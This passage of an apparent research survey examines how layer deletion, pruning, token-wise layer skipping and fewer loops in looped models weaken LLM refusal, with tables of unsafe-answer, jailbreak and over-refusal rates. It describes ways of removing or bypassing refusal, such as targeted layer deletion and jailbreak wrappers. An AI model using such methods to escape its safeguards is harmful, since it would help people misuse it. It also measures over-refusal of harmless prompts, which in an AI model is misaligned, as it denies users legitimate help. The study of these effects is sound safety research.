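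Another measurement by Azizi and colleagues casts doubt on the idea that refusal is the last behavior to disappear as layers are removed. They compared the probability of a fixed complying sentence with that of a fixed refusal, this time after removing Qwen3-1.7B's layers a quarter at a time. The intact model gave the complying sentence the higher probability for 2.5% of harmful prompts. With 21 of its 28 layers left, it did so for 81.5%. On harmless prompts the share rose much less, from 28% to 50%. The model's preference for refusing had therefore largely disappeared, but by then it scored 0.8% on GSM8K and most of its answers were broken. A probe could still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones about as well as in the intact model.

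### Losing a quarter of the layers

*SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) compared a method that skips layers separately for each token with two shortened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each with 24 layers instead of 32. One version followed *ShortGPT* (2024), which deletes the layers with the lowest Block Influence scores, measured on ordinary text, without retraining. The other followed LaCo, which merges layers. Neither method chooses layers based on their effect on refusal.

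| Test | Intact | ShortGPT | LaCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, HarmBench | 3.77% | 70.44% | 20.75% |
| Unsafe answers, StrongREJECT | 0.32% | 73.16% | 25.88% |
| Unsafe answers, WildJailbreak | 8.33% | 60.42% | 41.67% |
| Harmless prompts refused, XSTest | 4.40% | 76.80% | 46.40% |
| Looping answers, WildJailbreak | 0.00% | 97.92% | 88.54% |
| MMLU | 66.95% | 30.34% | 33.86% |
| GSM8K | 70.36% | 2.05% | 2.58% |
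| Programming, HumanEval+ | 31.10% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The drop in refusals in the top row is misleading on its own, because ShortGPT, a routine way of shrinking a model, left this one barely able to do anything. It scored close to guessing on MMLU and solved none of the programming problems. Nearly all of its answers to WildJailbreak, a set of harmful requests disguised as jailbreaks, fell into repetition.

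The refusal figures are hard to explain if the model was still working properly. If 70% of its answers to HarmBench's harmful requests were unsafe, it refused at most about 30% of them, yet it apparently refused 77% of the harmless XSTest prompts. Those prompts resemble harmful ones, but that wouldn't explain why a model refused them more often than truly harmful requests. More likely, the automatic judge was labeling damaged text. Li and Harris scored complete answers and did not filter out broken ones. Some looping answers may have begun with a few usable sentences, so the real rate of harmful help could be well above the intact model's 3.77% but still far below 70%.

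When Azizi and colleagues removed a quarter of Qwen3-1.7B's layers, the judge marked 3.1% of its answers to harmful prompts as harmful help, before filtering. The pruned model scored 0.8% on GSM8K, so it was about as damaged as the ShortGPT version. The two experiments used different models, prompts, judges and limits on answer length, and may have removed layers at different depths. Any of these differences could explain the gap between 3% and 70%, so unfiltered rates from models this damaged are weak evidence about refusal.

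The comparison between ShortGPT and LaCo is more informative because both used the same original model, prompts and judge. The two shortened models did about equally badly on GSM8K and MMLU, but the ShortGPT one gave more than three times as many unsafe answers on HarmBench. So two models with similar task scores can have very different safety scores, depending on how they were shortened.

A company would be unlikely to deploy either version by accident. The ShortGPT model's answers to WildJailbreak prompts averaged 1,014 tokens, close to the 1,024 limit, while the intact model's averaged 123. Each token passed through fewer layers, but a complete answer took about 3.4 times as much computation, so a company that removed layers to save money would soon notice that its costs had risen.

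### Retraining can restore ability without restoring refusal

An operator who removed this many layers would probably retrain the model before using it. This retraining is a more realistic way to lose refusal by accident, because the data may contain no refusals. Gromov and colleagues, for example, retrained their pruned models on ordinary web text.

*What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) examines small models before and after such retraining. Deleting layers reduced refusals of unsafe prompts in every model family, from 66–97%, depending on the family, to 29–51%. The paper detects refusals by matching phrases, and the results agreed with a human check on 92% of 240 answers, so the drop is probably real. But phrase matching doesn't show how many of the other answers gave usable help and how many were broken.

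The effect of retraining depended on the data. The intact Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. Retraining the pruned model on data that included safety examples restored much the same behavior, including the over-refusal, with as few as a million tokens. Another retraining method used no safety examples, and the resulting model refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones.

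The refusal gap, which is the refusal rate on unsafe prompts minus the rate on safe ones, was 0.46 in the intact model and 0.44 after retraining without safety examples. It barely changed because both rates fell by almost the same amount, so reporting only the gap would miss the drop. Users would find the retrained model less annoying because it refuses fewer safe prompts, but it would also fail to refuse half of the unsafe ones, compared with 3% before.

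*What Breaks and What Comes Back* found this trade-off in other cases too, since retraining that lowered over-refusal often also lowered refusal of unsafe prompts. It isn't clear how much of the loss comes from deleting layers, because light fine-tuning can disturb refusal even in a model with all its layers. However, the pruned models were already refusing much less before the retraining. In Qwen, retraining on a million tokens that included safety examples was enough to reverse this, which is a small addition for an operator who is retraining anyway.

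### Why the deletion studies disagree

The three studies that deleted layers without retraining differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Models | Layers removed | How they chose the layers | Broken answers | Ordinary tasks tested after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao, Li and colleagues | Four, 7–13 billion parameters | Up to half | By searching for harmful answers | Some rejected by GPT-4 | None in the main results |
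| Azizi and colleagues | Two, 1.5–1.7 billion | 1–10 of 28 | Not stated | Filtered out | GSM8K |
| Li and Harris | One, 8 billion | 8 of 32 | By general pruning methods | Included | Twelve benchmarks |

The choice of layers is probably the most important difference. Zhao, Li and colleagues looked for deletions that produced harmful answers, while Azizi and colleagues give no sign of having done so. Suppose refusal in a 28-layer model depended entirely on two layers. Deleting two layers at random would have a 14% chance of hitting at least one of them, and doing this in two such models would have about a 74% chance of missing the refusal layers in both. The control experiment could therefore easily have come out as it did even if a targeted deletion would have ended refusal.

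The control is still useful evidence about accidents. Deleting a layer or two without thinking about refusal is closer to what Azizi and colleagues did than to a deliberate search for a weakness. In their experiment, such cuts made the models worse at mathematics and less fluent before they noticeably increased help with harmful requests. But two small models from one developer are weak evidence for a general rule.

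Model size is a less convincing explanation. Azizi and colleagues used the smallest models of the three studies, and losing one layer matters more in a small model. But the small models in *What Breaks and What Comes Back* refused much less after pruning, so small size doesn't generally preserve refusal. None of these studies varied size while keeping the model family, the share of layers removed and the scoring the same.

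Broken text explains part of the disagreement. It probably inflated the unsafe-answer rates that Li and Harris found, and excluding it made refusal look more robust in the control experiment. It is less likely to explain the rise that Zhao, Li and colleagues saw, because GPT-4 was supposed to reject answers that made no sense.

None of the three studies shows that deleting layers can remove refusal and still leave a capable model. The search found deletions that led to harmful answers but didn't establish what the shortened models could still do. The general pruning methods left models with almost no abilities that anyone could misuse. When the cuts were mild enough to leave a working model, most of its refusals remained. To settle the question, researchers would have to choose one deletion in advance, test the same shortened model on new harmful prompts, harmless prompts and ordinary tasks,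 and report how many answers were readable.

### Pruning parts smaller than a layer

Other compression methods remove individual weights (pruning) or store them less precisely (quantization) but leave every layer in place. Azizi and colleagues cite Hong and colleagues (2024), who found that pruning and quantization changed measures of trustworthiness much more than they changed perplexity. They also cite Hasan and colleagues (2024), who made models more resistant to jailbreaks by pruning them. So compression doesn't always weaken safety, but a perplexity score won't show whether safety has improved or worsened.

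Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, tried to protect refusal during pruning. Their method removes channels, which are single inputs to a layer's weight matrices, and chooses them while the model is running. When a prompt produces activity like that of known harmful prompts, the method keeps the channels that are most active on harmful prompts. At 30% pruning, they report that one model refused 57% of the time with this protection, 38% without it, and 32% with random pruning.

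These figures need some caution because the paper's text attributes them to Llama-2-7B-chat but then gives different improvements for the same model, and some of its other numbers disagree with its table. But the protected method did better in all three models tested, which suggests that how much refusal a pruned model keeps depends on which parts are removed as well as how many. Patel and colleagues also saw toxicity scores fall at heavy pruning levels, but warn that this may reflect flatter, less coherent text rather than safer behavior.

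Removing certain weights can even make a model refuse more. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) gradually removed weights that were unusually active when Mistral-7B gave unsafe answers, until about 3% of the model's weights were gone. Unsafe answers fell from 22.8% to 1.17%. However, refusals of harmless prompts rose from 22.7% to 46.0%, and the model's score for general usefulness fell from 8.07 to 7.13.

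When Si and colleagues instead removed 3% of the weights evenly in one pass, the usefulness score fell to 2.70 and 11.2% of answers were still unsafe. The careful version removed about as much but left the model safer and far more capable. Deleting an entire layer is crude by comparison, because it removes everything the layer does, whether or not it relates to refusal.

This crudeness also limits layer deletion as an attack. Other changes to a model's weights can remove refusal with less damage. One such change, in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), raised the success rate of harmful HarmBench requests from 14.5% to 55.5% and passed a check that answer quality had not degraded.

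### Reordering and repeating layers

None of these studies measured refusal after reordering or repeating the layers of an ordinary transformer. Swapping layers generally harms a model's other abilities less than deleting them does, but refusal could be more sensitive to order. If the layers that detect harm were moved after those that turn detection into a refusal, the model could stop refusing.

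According to Li and Harris, Joshi and colleagues (2025) found that adding extra residual connections between layers could disrupt a model's safety behavior, so refusal can weaken even when every layer is still in place.

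## What skipping layers token by token does to refusal

Deleting a layer removes it for every token. Engineers can instead keep every layer and add a small network, called a router, that picks which layers each token passes through while the model runs. One such model skips about a quarter of its layers on average and still solves most grade-school math problems, which the same model could not do with a quarter of its layers deleted. Its refusals are therefore a better test of whether missing layers make safety behavior easy to remove than the refusals of a model that can barely write.

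### How a router chooses

Luo, Wang and Yan (2025), in *Adaptive Layer-skipping in Pre-trained LLMs*, describe FlexiDepth, a system they built mainly on the 32-layer Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The first 16 layers always run. Each of the last 16 has its own router, which reads a token's vector and gives it a score $g$ between 0 and 1. If the score is above a threshold $\tau$, the token goes through the layer. Otherwise it goes through an adapter, a much smaller MLP that stands in for the skipped layer. Leaving out normalization, the rule is

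$$h_\ell = \begin{cases} h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + g\,m_\ell & \text{if } g > \tau \\ h_{\ell-1} + (1-g)\,\mathrm{adapter}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) & \text{if } g \le \tau \end{cases}$$

where $a_\ell$ is the output of the layer's attention part and $m_\ell$ the output of its MLP.

In each layer, attention gives every token a "key" and a "value", which later tokens use to find and retrieve information from it. Later tokens still need this information when a token skips the layer, so FlexiDepth computes the skipped token's key and value and omits the rest of the layer's computation.

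Luo and colleagues froze the original weights and trained only the routers and adapters on Tulu-v2, a public collection of instructions and answers. The training rewards good next-token predictions and penalizes using more layers, but neither goal specifically protects refusal. The penalty grows with the square of a token's summed scores, so it is about four times as large for using all 16 optional layers as for using eight. After training, the model used about 22 layers per token to copy a paragraph and about 30 to continue one.

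Two similar systems use routers to select which parts of the model each token skips. *DiffSkip* (Luo, Wang and Yan, 2025) skips only the MLP part of a layer, and its router chooses based on how much the attention part has just changed the token's vector. A version without adapters scored zero on GSM8K. *Router-Tuning* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) trains only the routers, which make up less than 0.01% of the model, and the training takes under half an hour on one graphics card. Its routers can skip whole layers, attention parts or MLPs, and a skipped token's vector passes on unchanged.

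### Why companies would use it

Skipping layers saves computation but not necessarily time, because a server handles many requests at once and works best when they all go through the same layers. Da, Ferhatosmanoglu and Kalyvianaki (2026) found in *vSkipper* that FlexiDepth generated text 14.6 to 21.0% more slowly than the unmodified model in a standard setup, even though it skipped eight layers on average.

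They then built serving software that, at each layer, separates the tokens that go through it from those that skip it. On a server near capacity, this cut the average time to complete a request by 36.8% on GSM8K and by 13.6% on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, compared with the full model on ordinary serving software. Both models had to write answers of equal length, so the test measures only speed.

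The software skips layers only when it predicts that skipping will save time. It decides this separately for prefill, when the model reads the prompt, and decoding, when the model writes the answer one token at a time. A request can start decoding with all layers and switch to skipping if the server gets busier. If skipping weakens refusal, the model could refuse a prompt when the server is quiet but give harmful help in response to the same prompt when it is busy.

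### A capable model that refuses less

Li and Harris compared FlexiDepth and DiffSkip with the full-depth Llama model that both methods started from, using the same automatic judge that scored ShortGPT and LaCo.

| Test | Full depth | FlexiDepth | DiffSkip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, WildJailbreak | 8.33% | 41.67% | 31.25% |
| Unsafe answers, HarmBench | 3.77% | 11.95% | 11.95% |
| Unsafe answers, HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | 9.00% | 55.44% | 45.56% |
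| Unsafe answers, StrongREJECT | 0.32% | 1.60% | 2.24% |
| Harmless prompts refused, XSTest | 4.40% | 12.00% | 12.00% |
| Harmless prompts refused, WildJailbreak | 21.88% | 5.47% | 7.81% |
| Looping answers, WildJailbreak | 0.00% | 4.17% | 91.67% |
| MMLU | 66.95% | 65.52% | 63.43% |
| GSM8K | 70.36% | 65.66% | 63.28% |

FlexiDepth lost 1.4 points on MMLU and 4.7 on GSM8K, but gave five times as many unsafe answers on WildJailbreak. The reported percentages of unsafe answers match whole numbers out of 96 prompts, which would mean 40 unsafe answers instead of 8. Few of its answers fell into loops, so broken text can't explain the rise.

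DiffSkip is harder to judge because nearly all its WildJailbreak answers looped until they hit the length limit. About 95% of its GSM8K answers also looped, yet 63% were correct, so the model often gives a proper answer and then fails to stop. It could do the same with a harmful answer, so the looped WildJailbreak answers are still of some use.

Skipping layers token by token weakens refusal mostly on disguised requests. FlexiDepth gave unsafe answers to about 12% of HarmBench's plain requests, but to 55% of those wrapped in human-written jailbreaks. On StrongREJECT, also a set of plain requests, the rate stayed below 2%. An operator who tested the model only with plain requests could easily conclude that little had changed.

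On XSTest and HarmBench, FlexiDepth became worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. It refused fewer harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks but more of the harmless XSTest prompts, so the change was not simply a general drop in refusals.

Router-Tuning produced a more extreme result in a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Test | Intact Qwen | Skipping whole layers | Skipping attention | Skipping MLPs |
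|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, HarmBench | 4.40% | 81.13% | 34.59% | 42.14% |
| Unsafe answers, WildJailbreak | 52.08% | 72.92% | 67.71% | 69.79% |
| Harmless prompts refused, XSTest | 4.00% | 1.60% | 1.60% | 10.80% |
| GSM8K | 70.74% | 72.02% | 41.17% | 73.46% |
| MMLU | 73.57% | 55.54% | 57.78% | 68.50% |
| Programming, HumanEval+ | 74.39% | 52.44% | 45.12% | 56.10% |

The version that skips whole layers answered most plain harmful requests and still did grade-school math as well as the intact model. Only about 2% of its WildJailbreak answers looped. It lost 18 points on MMLU and 22 on programming, but it is still usable and refuses very little. The version that skips MLPs kept more of both its abilities and its refusals.

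It is less clear that skipping layers caused this. He et al. note that router training can be combined with LoRA, and LoRA fine-tuning could itself weaken refusal. One way to check is to run the skipped layers again and see whether refusal returns, but Li and Harris report that check only for FlexiDepth.

### Reading the prompt matters more than writing the answer

For this check, Li and Harris made FlexiDepth run all the layers it would otherwise have skipped, in prefill, in decoding or in both.

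| Skipped layers run again in | Unsafe, WildJailbreak | Unsafe, HarmBench | Unsafe, StrongREJECT | Harmless prompts refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither phase | 41.67% | 11.9% | 1.6% | 12.0% |
| Prefill only | 9.6% | 5.0% | 0.3% | 27.6% |
| Decoding only | 36.4% | 13.2% | 2.2% | 4.8% |
| Both | 7.6% | 5.0% | 0.6% | 7.2% |

Running the full model on the prompt removed most of the extra unsafe answers. Running it only on the answer removed few of them on WildJailbreak and none on the other two tests.

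In the WildJailbreak column, the three lower rates don't correspond to whole numbers out of 96, so they probably come from a different sample than the 41.67%. Comparing 9.6% with 36.4% is therefore more reliable than comparing either with the top row. The HarmBench rates don't have this problem and show the same pattern.

One likely reason for the difference is that prefill produces the first word of the answer, which the model predicts from the last token of the prompt. Li and Harris cite Qi and colleagues (2025), who showed that safety training can mostly affect the first few tokens of a reply. A model that has written "I cannot" will usually go on to refuse, even if later tokens skip layers. Prefill also produces keys and values that the model uses for every later token, so an error there affects the whole answer.

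With full-depth prefill and layers still skipped in decoding, the model refused 27.6% of the harmless XSTest prompts, more than twice as many as before. Some of the gain in safety may therefore come from refusing more prompts of every kind. Giving up layer skipping and running all the layers in both phases brought over-refusal down to 7.2% and kept unsafe answers low.

The last row also helps separate the effect of skipping from that of the extra training on Tulu-v2. The training couldn't have damaged refusal in the original layers, because their weights were frozen. Running all of them brings the rate back to 7.6%, close to the full-depth model's 8.33%, which confirms that refusal survives in those layers. The two rates needn't match exactly, because FlexiDepth multiplies a layer's MLP output by $g$ even when the token runs the layer.

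The training still matters because it determined which tokens skip which layers and what the adapters add in their place. Restoring a skipped layer also removes the adapter's output, so the experiment can't show whether refusal failed because the layer was missing or because the adapter was a poor substitute. An adapter trained mostly on ordinary instructions might reproduce what a layer does for a recipe request but not for a jailbreak.

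Some newer systems already run prefill at full depth. *AVERT* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives each request a budget, such as 60% of the layers on average, and a router spreads it over the answer. The prompt and the first two decoding steps always use every layer. This design was meant to reduce the computation used in decoding, but it also keeps every layer in the part of the computation that mattered most for FlexiDepth's refusals. That does not guarantee that refusal is preserved, because AVERT also fine-tunes the model with LoRA, and skipped tokens leave no keys or values for later ones. The main evaluation measures answer quality, mathematics and instruction-following, not refusal.

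### One layer at a time

To see whether a few of the skipped layers matter more than the rest, Li and Harris restored the last 16 layers one at a time rather than all at once. On the WildJailbreak prompts used for this test, FlexiDepth gave unsafe answers 50.0% of the time before any layer was restored, versus 41.67% in the main comparison. Restoring either of two layers during prefill cut the rate to 21.9%. Restoring a third cut it only to 46.9%, restoring a fourth had no effect, and restoring some others increased it.

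One of the two helpful layers made no difference when Li and Harris restored it only in decoding. The rates are consistent with a set of only 32 prompts, on which a fall from 50.0% to 21.9% is a drop from 16 unsafe answers to 7. Testing 16 layers with three choices of phase gives 48 results, and the best of them would probably look somewhat worse on new prompts. Still, restoring a single layer achieved much of the improvement that came from restoring all of them, so the number of layers a model runs is a poor guide to how safe it is.

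The damage to refusal happens after the model has detected signs of harm. A probe on the last prompt token at layer 16 ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 94.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. FlexiDepth always runs its first 16 layers, so during prefill the vector at that depth is the same as in the original model. Li and Harris also found that 62 of 200 harmful prompts still registered as dangerous at layer 20 but received harmful answers. Other researchers found the same gap between recognizing harm and refusing in models with all their layers.

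To test the later layers' role directly, the researchers changed a single decision to skip or run a layer during prefill and compared the two answers to the same prompt. In one example, the model refused to write a fake news report about a government disaster, but began writing it when they skipped one later layer. In cases where two automatic judges agreed, skipping one layer turned six refusals into harmful compliance, and running a layer that had been skipped turned one harmful answer into a refusal. Another 170 refusals didn't change.

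Losing one later layer can change the outcome, but this happened in only six of 176 cases, about 3%. Most refusals survive the loss of any one layer tested. FlexiDepth skips several layers for many tokens, and the combined effect of these skips presumably explains its much larger loss of refusal.

Li and Harris also took the layer-16 vector from a request for a tutorial on exploiting login vulnerabilities and put it into a request for a tutorial on repairing them. The model first said that it wasn't capable of providing tutorials, then explained how to repair the vulnerabilities anyway. A random vector of the same length didn't produce the refusal-like opening. This is a single case, but it suggests that the vector carried a tendency to refuse without replacing the task.

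### Training the router to protect refusal

If which layers are skipped matters more than how many, a router could learn to make safer choices. Li and Harris's system, SafeDepth, keeps the Llama weights frozen and can skip any of the 32 layers, using an adapter in place of each skipped layer. Its router takes as input the token's vector, the layer's position and whether the model is in prefill or decoding. Li and Harris train each adapter to imitate the layer it replaces before they train the router.

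Phase I trains the router and adapters together to run fewer layers while keeping the predictions close to the full model's. It is similar to FlexiDepth's training and uses no safety feedback.

Phase II changes only the router. When the model gives an unsafe answer, the training procedure tries different layer choices and has the model answer again. It searches first for a layer where a different choice makes the answer safe, then for the individual prompt tokens responsible. A change counts as a success only if the new answer is safe, complete and not broken. The change is sometimes to run a skipped layer and sometimes to skip one that had run. If no single change works, the procedure tries small combinations.

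The router then learns to prefer the successful changes. For request $i$, let $C_i$ be all the changes tried, $P_i$ the successful ones and $S_i(G)$ the router's score for change $G$. Averaged over requests, the main part of the training loss is

$$-\log \frac{\sum_{G \in P_i} e^{S_i(G)}}{\sum_{G \in C_i} e^{S_i(G)}}$$

Suppose four changes were tried and one worked. If the router scores the one that worked 2 and the others 0, the fraction is 0.71 and the loss is 0.34. Raising that score to 4 brings the fraction to 0.95 and the loss to 0.05. A second term preserves choices that already give safe and useful answers, so the router doesn't learn to refuse everything. Once trained, the router makes its choices without a judge or a second attempt.

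SafeDepth did better than FlexiDepth on all five sets of harmful requests. It roughly halved the rate on HarmBench, from 11.95% to 5.72%, and on HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks, from 55.44% to 25.25%. The rate on WildJailbreak fell proportionally less, from 41.67% to 30.21%, although Phase II had trained on other prompts from the same collection. Over-refusal on XSTest fell from 12.00% to 4.00%, so the model did not become safer just by refusing more.

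But SafeDepth's 30.21% is still more than three times the full-depth model's 8.33%. Out of 96 prompts, SafeDepth gave 29 unsafe answers, DiffSkip gave 30, and the full-depth model gave 8. SafeDepth recovers part of the safety that skipping loses, but on this test it gave only one fewer unsafe answer than DiffSkip, though DiffSkip's looping makes that comparison less useful. On harder jailbreaks too, an operator who cared mainly about refusal would do better to run every layer.

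Phase II seems to help. Without it, 46.80% of WildJailbreak answers were unsafe and the model refused 15.20% of XSTest prompts. As with the restoration test, the 46.80% may come from a different set of prompts than the 30.21%. Phase II lowered accuracy on GSM8K math problems only slightly, from 67.78% to 66.64%.

SafeDepth lost more on general knowledge, scoring 58.79% on MMLU, about eight points below the full-depth model and almost seven below FlexiDepth. FlexiDepth doesn't skip layers in the first half of the model because skipping early layers tends to do more harm. SafeDepth can skip them, which may explain part of the loss.

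Whether SafeDepth saves computation depends on the prompts. It used 29.7% less than the full-depth model on GSM8K but about 35% more on WildJailbreak, because its answers there averaged 252 tokens, compared with 123 for the full-depth model. A refusal takes a sentence or two while a harmful answer can run to several paragraphs, so a model that skips layers but refuses less can use more computation overall.

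Skipping layers can occasionally make a model refuse a request that the full model would answer. Li and Harris give two examples, a request for a fake skincare testimonial and a request for a crime plan presented as research for a novel. Full-depth Llama and FlexiDepth answered both, but SafeDepth refused both. Li and Harris chose these examples afterwards, so they don't show how often this happens.

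### Earlier signs from early exit

Early exit is a simpler way to save computation. The model skips every layer after an intermediate one. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried a version of this on Llama 2-13B-Chat in 2024. For the first token of the answer, they sent the vector from an intermediate layer straight to the final layer. Their 100 test prompts were harmful requests reworded to sound more innocent, though the rewording had made about a tenth of them harmless.

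The model responded to 39% of the prompts without exiting early and to 40% with the best exit, so no single exit raised the rate much. For 55% of the prompts, at least one of the exits counted produced a response. Counting this way gives each prompt several chances to succeed, as in the search for harmful layer deletions. The judge also counted mere willingness to answer as a response. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that stopping early generally removes refusal.

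In *Layer-wise Alignment*, Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2025) found a stronger effect in models that accept both images and text. These models have an image encoder, a separate stack of layers that turns a picture into vectors for the language model. The researchers paired harmful text with harmless pictures and took the pictures' vectors from an earlier encoder layer than usual. All three models they tested became more likely to give harmful answers.

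The language model in this experiment kept all its layers. Refusal failed because those layers received vectors unlike the ones they received in training, which can also happen after a skip. On a test made from ten harmful texts and ten pictures, LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers 64.6% of the time, averaged across exits. Safety training that used the early-exit vectors lowered that rate to 38.0% and barely changed accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures. On another set of harmful requests, the same training lowered the rate from 50.6% to 10.5%.

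Early exit can also save time without changing the model's output. In speculative decoding, a shortened version of the model drafts several tokens, and the full model checks them before they become part of the answer. *SpecBound* (2026) describes such a system, in which early layers produce the draft and every output token passes through all the layers during the check. The answer, including any refusal, is therefore the same as the full model's.

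## What running fewer loops does to refusal in models that reuse their layers

Running an ordinary transformer at reduced depth takes some preparation, such as training a router or finding layers that can be removed. Recurrent-depth models, which reuse one block of weights, need no such preparation because an operator can reduce the number of loops by changing one setting. Ouro, an open family of these models, normally runs four loops, so an operator has only three shallower versions to try. With two loops, Ouro still solves most grade-school math problems, but the smaller models in the family give harmful help much more often.

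### One block, run several times

Let $x$ be the input text and $h_k$ the model's internal state after $k$ loops. Each loop computes

$$h_{k+1} = f(h_k, x)$$

where $f$ is the shared block. The output step reads the state after the last loop. Every loop uses the same weights, so nothing in the architecture fixes the number of loops. Stopping after two of four loops roughly halves the computation and deletes nothing.

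*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ouro, a family of models that repeat their whole stack of layers. The 1.4-billion-parameter version has 24 layers, so four loops take 96 layer computations per token. The 2.6-billion-parameter version has 48 layers, so four loops take 192. Both sizes come as a base model and as a "Thinking" model with extra training in written reasoning.

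*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes Huginn-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that repeats only its middle layers. Two layers run once at the start, four run in a loop, and two run once at the end. With the usual 32 loops, that makes 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layer computations. Each loop also receives the original input. The design draws on research showing that only the middle layers of an ordinary transformer are interchangeable. In *From Growing to Looping*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026) later found that models looping only the middle layers were more robust to layer swaps than models looping the whole stack.

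Both families learned to make predictions at several depths. Zhu and colleagues scored Ouro's predictions after every loop during pretraining, and Geiping and colleagues varied Huginn's loop count at random around an average of 32. Training therefore exposed the output step to states produced by fewer loops, whereas deleting half the layers of an ordinary model gives its output step unfamiliar states.

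Operators have a clear reason to use fewer loops. Each loop adds a full pass through the block and normally another set of stored keys and values, so delay and memory use grow (*LoopCoder-v2*, 2026). Later loops also improve accuracy less. The Ouro-1.4B base model scored 41.2% on MMLU with one loop, 60.4% with two, 66.7% with three and 67.5% with four, so the fourth loop added a third to the computation but less than one point to the score.

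### Refusal at two loops

Azizi and colleagues tested three Ouro models at every loop count with the 260 harmful prompts, 200 harmless prompts and 120 GSM8K problems they used on ordinary transformers. Half of the harmless prompts matched harmful ones by topic, so a model couldn't do well just by refusing sensitive subjects. The researchers measured refusal in four ways:

- They let the model answer normally.
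- They cut its reasoning short and made it give an answer, because some models used up their whole allowance thinking.
- They trimmed each prompt's answers to the length of the shortest one it received at any depth.
- They compared the probabilities of a fixed complying sentence and a fixed refusal.

The table gives the results for normal answers. As before, the refusal and compliance rates cover only answers that passed the filter for broken text.

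| Model | Loops | Answers to harmful prompts that passed | GSM8K | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 1 | 58.5% | 43.3% | 66.4% | 40.0% | 27.0% |
| | 2 | 88.1% | 70.0% | 71.6% | 15.1% | 23.6% |
| | 3 | 92.3% | 71.7% | 84.6% | 12.0% | 11.7% |
| | 4 | 92.3% | 78.3% | 88.7% | 15.0% | 7.9% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 1 | 37.7% | 30.8% | 30.6% | 17.3% | 62.2% |
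| | 2 | 99.2% | 69.2% | 70.5% | 6.2% | 20.5% |
| | 3 | 99.6% | 79.2% | 85.7% | 7.2% | 5.4% |
| | 4 | 100% | 77.5% | 87.3% | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 1 | 96.2% | 51.7% | 59.6% | 13.3% | 34.4% |
| | 2 | 100% | 78.3% | 86.2% | 6.1% | 5.4% |
| | 3 | 100% | 78.3% | 88.1% | 6.5% | 3.8% |
| | 4 | 100% | 80.0% | 88.5% | 5.0% | 3.5% |

With two loops instead of four, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking kept 89% of its GSM8K accuracy (83 problems solved, down from 93), but its harmful compliance rose from 3.8% to 20.5% (from 10 harmful answers to 53). Nearly all its answers were readable, so broken text can't explain the rise. The Ouro-1.4B base model changed in much the same way, but Ouro-2.6B-Thinking was almost as safe with two loops as with four.

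Dropping only the fourth loop, the cut that reduces ability the least, barely affected refusal in either Thinking model. Two loops may also be too few for demanding work. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, left two loops out of their tests of the Thinking models because that setting produced too many repetitive answers on some hard tasks. The risk to refusal at two loops is therefore greatest for an operator whose users mostly ask easy questions.

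### Refusal at one loop

Ouro-2.6B-Thinking gives the clearest result at one loop, because 96% of its answers passed the filter for broken answers. Its harmful compliance rose from 3.5% to 34.4%. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking reached 62.2%, but only 98 of its 260 answers passed. If every broken answer counts as harmless, 61 of the 260 were harmful, compared with 10 at full depth.

The exact rates depend on the scoring. With a larger judge model from the same developer, the one-loop figures were 20.4% for the 2.6-billion-parameter model and 46.9% for the smaller one, but fewer loops still led to more help with harmful requests. The main tests always used the model's most likely next token. When Azizi and colleagues selected Ouro-1.4B-Thinking's tokens partly at random, its one-loop compliance averaged 33.2%, about half the original figure. Its refusal gap also shrank, from 0.133 to 0.029, so it was even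 worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

The comparison of fixed sentences supports the result in the two smaller models. For example, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking favored the complying sentence for 40.5% of harmful prompts at full depth and 77.0% at one loop, while the rate for harmless prompts barely changed. This method found no effect in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, so the evidence for that model comes from the text it generated.

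Jailbreaks remained a bigger threat than a low loop count. On a set of 100 harmful prompts, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking gave harmful help 8.0% of the time at full depth and 44.7% of the time at one loop. A standard role-play jailbreak raised the rate to 71.7% at full depth and 83.0% at one loop. Users can try the jailbreak even if they can't control the number of loops.

### Does refusal fail before other abilities?

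Azizi and colleagues claim that recurrent-depth models lose refusal first when they run fewer loops. To support this, they compared how much of the refusal gap and how much of GSM8K accuracy each model kept at one loop.

| Model | Refusal gap kept | GSM8K accuracy kept | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 35.9% | 55.3% | −19.4 (−40.6 to 1.7) |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 16.1% | 39.8% | −23.7 (−43.0 to −4.6) |
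| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 55.5% | 64.6% | −9.0 (−25.0 to 7.2) |

Refusal fell faster than task ability in all three models, but the difference was significant only in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking. The intervals for the other two models include zero.

The order in which the model loses refusal and ability also depends on the task. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking's score on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level science and mathematics problems, fell from 71.6% with four loops to 2.2% with one. On problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, it fell from 46.3% to 25.0% with two loops. With two loops, the model thus kept 54% of its AIME score and 78% of its refusal gap. The two groups used different settings, so the comparison is rough. But this model seems to lose hard mathematics before refusal, and refusal before easy mathematics, which limits what someone could do with the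 unsafe version.

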